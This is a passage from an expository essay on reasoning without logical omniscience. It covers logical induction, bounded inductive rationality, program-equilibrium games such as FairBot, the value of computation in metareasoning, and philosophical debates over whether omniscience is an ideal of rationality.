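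Coherence doesn't determine a starting credence either, since Pettigrew's student could begin at 0.6 or 0.01, but it does restrict how her credences fit together on every day. Any particular version of the algorithm gives a definite price for each sentence on each day. But those prices depend on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which it lists the traders, so there is no special reason to think they are right.

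We can't even work out in advance how long to wait for good prices. Suppose a program could tell us, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. To find out whether S is a theorem, we could search for a proof while checking its price after the days given for margins of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If S is a theorem, we would find a proof. If it isn't, its price has a limit below 1, so we would eventually find the price outside a margin that it would be within if S were a theorem. We could therefore decide whether any sentence is a theorem. No program can do this for Peano arithmetic, so no program can give us these days for any logical inductor.

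The known algorithm is also extremely slow. It tries possible sets of prices one after another and checks each set against every row of a truth table for the traded sentences. To protect herself from fast traders, the reasoner therefore needs far more time than any of them has. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The account shows that a computable reasoner can do without logical omniscience, but it shows much less about a bounded one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory sets no upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task will need.

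The theory also explains little about individual inferences. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the theory, that how their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". When a lemma appears on the list, the prices of other sentences may change, but only because of how thousands of traders' orders combine. Peirce's graphs and Bjerring and Skipper's counted steps explain much more about what a reasoner gains from a single proof step.

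### Making choices without omniscience

A logical inductor has credences but doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer 2023) develops a theory of choice for agents that are not logically omniscient. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent can do every relevant calculation before she chooses. This assumption is unrealistic, and it can lead to contradictions when other agents try to predict her. Suppose that Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails, and that Ann wins if their choices match and Bob wins if they differ. If each could calculate the other's choice and respond to it, no pair of choices would be possible.

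In their theory, the agent considers hypotheses that a program can compute efficiently and that promise her specific rewards. Roughly, she must test each hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that promise high rewards and keep their promises. For example, suppose she can choose each day between 15 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a new distant digit of pi is 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and promises an average of 20 cents. If she tests it often enough, she will find that the tickets pay only about 10 cents on average. Another hypothesis recommends the 15 cents and always keeps its promise. She will come to take the 15 cents almost every day, without computing any of the digits in advance. She still has to test the ticket now and then, but she can do so less and less often.

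In a review of earlier work, *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) also describes this theory in terms of a market, in which the agent gives each decision to the trader that bids most for it. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards.) A trader that paid 20 cents for the right to decide, and then got back 10 cents on average, would soon run out of money. The paper presents the main results of this theory and of logical induction as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the economists' idea that nobody can reliably beat a market because its prices already reflect the available information. Evidence could refute the hypothesis for real markets, but a logical inductor satisfies its version by definition. The achievement was to prove that a program can find such prices.

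Oesterheld and colleagues also study games between several of these agents. They prove what game theorists call a folk theorem, a result about the range of outcomes that players can settle into.

### Programs that read each other's code

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses games between programs that can read each other's code before they act. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it.

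Each FairBot needs a proof about what the other will do, so it isn't obvious what two of them will do. Levine explains that they cooperate, by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. Under Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. Let S be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. Peano arithmetic can prove this fact about the two programs, so by Löb's theorem it also proves S. Both FairBots therefore find a proof and cooperate.

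If FairBot can search only for proofs up to a certain length, it will treat an opponent whose cooperation requires a longer proof the same as one that will defect. Levine suggests that a program could use logical induction to form a degree of confidence about an unfamiliar opponent before any proof is available. The program would assign a probability to "the opponent cooperates" and revise it as more theorems were proved.

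This would let the program respond to evidence that falls short of proof. But the criterion allows any price on a given day, so it guarantees nothing about a single meeting with a new opponent. It is more useful for a long series of opponents whose code a fast program can write out. The guarantees also cover opponents designed to be unpredictable. Suppose the nth opponent cooperates exactly when the price of "the nth opponent cooperates" on day n is below 0.5. These are paradoxical sentences again, so the price on day n approaches 0.5.

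## When to stop thinking, and whether omniscience is an ideal

Logical induction guarantees nothing about any single day, but people often have to decide right away whether to think further or act on the credences they have. The American statistician Leonard Savage, who had given the theory of rational choice its best-known axioms, admitted in 1967 that his theory could not guide this decision. It assumes that people act on every consequence of what they know. To comply with it, someone betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

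Suppose she wins $10 for naming the digit correctly and nothing otherwise. She thinks all ten digits are equally likely, so a guess is worth $1 on average. If she computes the digit at a cost of c dollars, she is certain to win and ends up with 10 − c dollars. So computing is better when 10 − c > 1, which means when it costs less than $9.

| Cost of computing | Result of computing | Average result of guessing | Better choice |
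|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | +$8 | +$1 | compute |
| $9 | +$1 | +$1 | either |
| $12 | −$2 | +$1 | guess |

An omniscient reasoner already knows the digit and collects $10. Computing it can't improve her choice, so the computation is worth nothing to her even before we subtract its cost. Savage's theory treats everyone as if they were omniscient. If the computation costs $2, the theory gives an ordinary person no reason to carry it out, although she would gain $7 by doing so. If it costs $12, the theory still requires her to name the right digit, which she can be sure of doing only by computing it and losing $2.

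### Good's two proposals

The British statistician I. J. Good made two proposals that together deal with this bet. One was to allow what he called dynamic probabilities, which can change through thinking alone. For example, the credence that 10¹² + 39 is prime rose from 3.6% to 13.6% as the reasoner tested small factors. Good was especially interested in chess, where a player's opinion of a move changes as he analyses it, although the position stays the same.

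His other proposal was to take the cost of thinking into account. According to CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on research into the mind, he distinguished Type I rationality, which means choosing whatever has the highest expected value, from Type II rationality, which means doing the same after allowing for the cost of deliberation. In Savage's bet, a Type I reasoner names the correct digit, while a Type II reasoner computes it if that costs less than $9 and otherwise guesses.

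The second proposal depends on the first, because someone already certain of the digit could not value a guess at $1. Without the second proposal, a reasoner would have little reason to stop thinking. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, since we can always ignore it. If thinking were free too, the reasoner might as well continue for as long as it could change her choice.

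### What a computation is worth

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a rule for choosing individual computations. The value of a computation is

(expected value of the choice she will make after it) − (expected value of her best choice now) − (its cost).

She should carry out the most valuable computation available, and act when none has positive value. In Savage's bet, the value of computing the digit is 10 − 1 − c, or 9 − c.

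*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu 1999), a summary of part of Russell and Wefald's book, lists two cases where computing is not worthwhile: when its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, and when it can't make a difference. The theory assumes that the reasoner, like a chess player, knows what each action will lead to but not how good the result will be. Suppose a player thinks move A gives him a 60% chance of winning and move B a 50% chance. A minute's analysis will change his estimate for B to either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. Half the time he will switch to B and gain 20 percentage points, so the analysis raises his chance of winning by 10 points on average, less whatever he loses by using up the minute. If it could change his estimate for B only to 55% or 45%, he would play A in either case, and the analysis would be worth nothing.

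A reasoner who evaluates computations one at a time can stop too early. Suppose she wins $10 for saying correctly whether 10¹² + 39 is prime, and has ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as factors. Her credence that it is prime is 13.6%, so the answer "not prime" is worth $8.64. Testing 7 can't change her answer, because finding that 7 is a factor would confirm it, and finding that it isn't would raise her credence only to 15.8%. No single test can change her answer until she has ruled out roughly all the primes up to 2,300 and her credence is close to 50%. If she judged the tests one by one, she would find the next one worthless and stop. But all 78,495 remaining tests together would settle the question and raise her expected winnings to $10, so they are worth doing if they cost less than $1.36 in total.

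She could avoid this mistake by considering every possible series of computations, but this would usually take far too long. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes selecting computations optimally as intractable and proposes a program that learns a policy for it. The method uses two limits: the information gained from computing is worth at least what we would estimate by looking one step ahead, and at most what a complete answer would be worth. For our reasoner, these limits are $0 and $1.36.

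### Deciding how long to think

The person in Savage's bet has to know the cost of computing before she can compare it with $9. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be $2 or $16, and can pay 50 cents to find out which. Deciding whether to pay takes another calculation, so she could first ask whether that calculation is worth the effort, and so on. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) calls this the regress problem. It arises whenever we treat the limits on someone's thinking as part of the decision she has to make. Adding another level of reasoning about reasoning doesn't help, because we would then have to ask how much time to spend on that level (CogSci Summaries, notes on a paper by Russell).

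One reply is that she can follow a fixed policy without deliberating about it. Peirce made a similar point about proofs when he observed that a reasoner must at some point follow a rule without first proving that she may. We can compare several policies for the bet:

| Policy | Result if computing costs $2 | Result if it costs $16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always guess | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| always compute | $8 | −$6 | $1 |
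| compute, but give up and guess after spending $2 | $8 | −$1 | $3.50 |
| pay 50 cents to learn the cost, then compute only if it is $2 | $7.50 | 50 cents | $4 |

The last policy is the best of these, but if you had to pay $1.20 to learn the cost, its average would fall to $3.30 and giving up after $2 would be better. Someone who has learned a good policy from experience or teaching doesn't have to do these sums. If Pomerance had been in the habit of looking for a trick for one minute and then trying divisors, he might well have factored 8051 in time.

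Choosing a policy also takes thought, so the same regress might seem to arise there. Russell replied by judging the design of the reasoner instead of each decision. A program has what he called bounded optimality if, over the range of problems it will face, no other program that could run on the same machine would do better. Its results already reflect the time it spends on deliberation at every level. The regress doesn't start, because a program can meet this standard even if nobody has shown that it does.

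This answers the regress, but it gives little guidance to someone who doesn't know which program is best. It also requires a range of problems, because for a single bet on a single digit, the best program would simply print that digit. Trivial programs of this kind also made trouble for Aaronson's account of knowledge. Schwarz wanted a theory of limited reasoners that does not depend on how a particular mind works, and bounded optimality doesn't meet that aim because its standard depends on the machine.

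Thorstad discusses the regress together with a second puzzle, that good deliberation can lead to a choice that seems irrational. If computing the digit costs $12, the person in the bet sensibly decides to guess. She says 4, although what she knows entails that the digit is 7. Philosophers have tried to solve this puzzle by weakening the requirements of rationality so that her guess meets them, or by counting behaviour as rational if it results from rational deliberation. The second solution fits the idea of judging policies, but it can't be complete. If someone shows her the digit just before she answers, she shouldn't still say 4, even though her decision to guess was a good one.

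### Kelly and the bear cub

Her guess may be the best she can do and still fall short of a higher standard. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some theories of rationality are meant to accommodate the limits of human thinking, while on others those limits are irrelevant to how people ought to reason. In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, Smithies (2015) defends a theory of the second kind, on which ideal rationality requires certainty about every logical truth.

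The philosopher Richard Foley objected that if ignorance of logic is a departure from ideal rationality, ignorance of ordinary facts should be one too. David Christensen answered him in 2004 with a story about two hikers. Kelly knows that there is a grizzly cub close by and that being close to one is dangerous, but she doesn't connect the two facts. Cherry knows about the danger too, but not that Kelly is near a cub. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argued that if we removed every mistake like hers, we would end up with logical omniscience. We could still be ignorant of ordinary facts, such as where the bears are.

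Smithies also compares two demons. One gives its victim false sensory experiences, so she has many false beliefs about the world but may still be perfectly rational. The other makes contradictions seem true to its victim, which does make her less rational. Smithies's explanation is that experience justifies our beliefs about the world, while logical truths themselves justify our belief in them. On this view, everyone has justification for believing every logical truth, whether or not anyone has proved it. Someone who guesses that a theorem is true has as much justification available as someone who has proved it, but only the second person bases her belief on that justification.

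### Falling short without blame

No human could be logically omniscient, and it seems odd to require the impossible. Smithies replies that people may be unable to avoid being irrational. A patient with the delusion that an impostor has replaced his wife may be unable to give up his belief, but it is still irrational. Christensen similarly wrote that in epistemology "we need not grade on effort". Smithies also distinguishes two senses of "ought". In one sense, people ought to meet an ideal whether or not they can. In the other, which goes with praise and blame, they ought only to come as close to it as they can.

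The two standards can conflict. Christensen imagined someone who has proved a complicated theorem and checked the proof several times, and asked whether she should bet her house against a nickel that the theorem is correct. Smithies says that she should accept the bet by ideal standards, because the theorem is certain, but refuse it by ordinary standards, because she knows that she makes mistakes.

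Limited people may reasonably ask why they should care about an ideal that would have them risk their houses for a nickel. Smithies answers that ordinary standards approximate the ideal, and require us to choose the best option we can reach by good reasoning. He does not mean that credences are better whenever they are numerically nearer to the ideal ones. Suppose someone is given a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, so complicated that she can't tell which are which. The ideal credences are 1 and 0, but Smithies thinks she should give each statement 0.5. If she moved half her credences to 0.6 and half to 0.4 at random, she should expect her average squared error to rise from 0.25 to 0.26. By luck she might move them all in the right direction, but this would not make her more rational.

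One objection to Smithies's ideal comes from evidence about our own reliability. Suppose a flawless reasoner proves a theorem, and trustworthy doctors then mistakenly tell her that she has taken a drug that makes people accept bad proofs. It seems dogmatic for her to remain certain. But if she should become less certain, ideal rationality doesn't always require certainty about logical truths. Smithies holds that such evidence doesn't weaken her justification and at most prevents her from using it. On this view, an ideal reasoner would still have to remain certain of the theorem despite having good reason to distrust her certainty.

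### Does getting closer help?

Christensen and Smithies both rely on the idea that we can approach an ideal we can't reach. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel examines what people gain from approaching such an ideal. In an earlier paper, she and Glauber De Bona showed that, for suitable measures of incoherence and accuracy, certain ways of making credences less incoherent always make them more accurate, though other ways may not.

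The earlier credences about the number in the envelope illustrate this. She had credence 0.6 in A (it is a prime above 3) and 0.5 in C (its square is one more than a multiple of 24). These are incoherent because A entails C. The table gives their inaccuracy, measured as before by squared distance from the truth.

| Credences in A and C | If the number is 7 | If it is 25 | If it is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
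| 0.6 and 0.5 (original) | 0.410 | 0.610 | 0.610 |
| 0.57 and 0.53 (less incoherent) | 0.406 | 0.546 | 0.606 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (coherent) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If she moves both credences a little towards each other, she becomes more accurate whatever the number is. If she lowers her credence in A to 0.5, she becomes fully coherent, but less accurate if the number is 7.

She has to know that A entails C to make the safe change. Raising her credence in an unproved theorem, or lowering it in a refutable statement, would guarantee that she becomes more accurate. But she can't use this guarantee until she knows whether the statement is a theorem or refutable.

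Actions that are closer to the ideal can also turn out worse. Smithies borrows Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Ideally, he would shake his opponent's hand. But he is so angry that he might hit the man with his racquet, so he should leave the court at once. Walking over to his opponent would be closer to what an ideal loser would do, but riskier for both of them.

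### Is omniscience an ideal at all?

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, rejects logical omniscience as an ideal. He distinguishes two meanings of "ideal". A theory may idealise by ignoring limits on time and memory, as physicists sometimes ignore friction. This simplifies the theory, but doesn't show that anyone ought to be omniscient. Alternatively, an ideal reasoner may be someone who never breaks a rule of rationality. Dogramaci sees no reason why such a person would have unlimited memory or speed, because "Calculate faster!" is not a rule of rationality.

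Dogramaci follows Gilbert Harman, who advised people not to clutter their minds with useless consequences. Someone who knows that birds fly need not infer that either birds fly or the moon is made of cheese. On Dogramaci's version, a person must believe a consequence of what she knows only if she is or ought to be interested in it, and it is either simple or something she recognises as a consequence. Kelly breaks this rule because she ought to be interested in whether she is in danger. She would not break it by failing to work out a theorem she had no reason to care about.

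This seems a better explanation of Kelly's mistake than Christensen's, because it accounts for her case without requiring anything about theorems that don't concern her. It also answers Christensen's comparison with chess, where we understand what ideal play would be even though nobody achieves it. Unlike a chess player, who has to make some move, a thinker can often have no opinion. Dogramaci replies to Smithies that even if we have justification for every logical truth, this may only permit us to believe it.

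Dogramaci also builds on Hacking's idea that people have to respect only the logical facts they know. He changes "know" to "can know", so that nobody can escape an obvious conclusion by refusing to believe it. He assumes that people can know simple consequences, but can't know remote ones like Fermat's last theorem without a proof. Once a person is considering a statement and evidence that lets her know it, she must give it a credence of 1.

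Easy steps may add up to an excessive demand here too. Suppose an engineer ought to care whether a bridge is safe, and its safety follows from what she knows in a hundred simple steps. If she also ought to be interested in every step, Dogramaci's rule requires her to believe the first one, then the second, and eventually the conclusion. He could reply that she only has to be interested in steps whose relevance she can see. But it is also unclear what she "can know". Testing 78,495 possible factors of 10¹² + 39 might take weeks by hand, but a laptop does it in a fraction of a second. Whether she can know that the number is prime may therefore depend on whether she has a laptop with her, so the notion seems to involve the time computation takes as well.

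### What to do with an unproved statement today

Suppose she has no laptop and has to say today whether 10¹² + 39 is prime. She has ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as factors.

| Standard | Her credence that it is prime | Whether to test more factors |
|---|---|---|
| Smithies's ideal rationality, if we extend it to arithmetic | 1 | no need |
| Smithies's ordinary rationality | what good reasoning supports, here about 13.6% | no specific rule |
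| Dogramaci | none required if she has no reason to care; otherwise one that respects what she can know | no specific rule |
| Pettigrew | any that fits the possibilities she has not ruled out | yes, if she expects it to be worth the effort |
| Good, and Russell and Wefald | her current estimate, 13.6% | yes, if all the tests together cost less than $1.36 |
| Bounded optimality | whatever the best program for her range of problems would give | as that program would |

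If the tests take too much work, someone whose credence that the number is prime is 13.6% should answer "not prime". Her answer will be wrong, but it counts against her only under the first standard in the table.

Goldbach's conjecture is harder because nobody knows what a proof would cost, or whether there is one. Zeilberger's imaginary report estimated the conjecture's probability and put the cost of settling it for certain at $10 billion. If the probability were 0.99999, a proof would add only a hundredth of a cent to the value of a $10 bet on the conjecture. This calculation leaves out whatever else mathematicians would learn from the proof, such as methods they could use on other problems.
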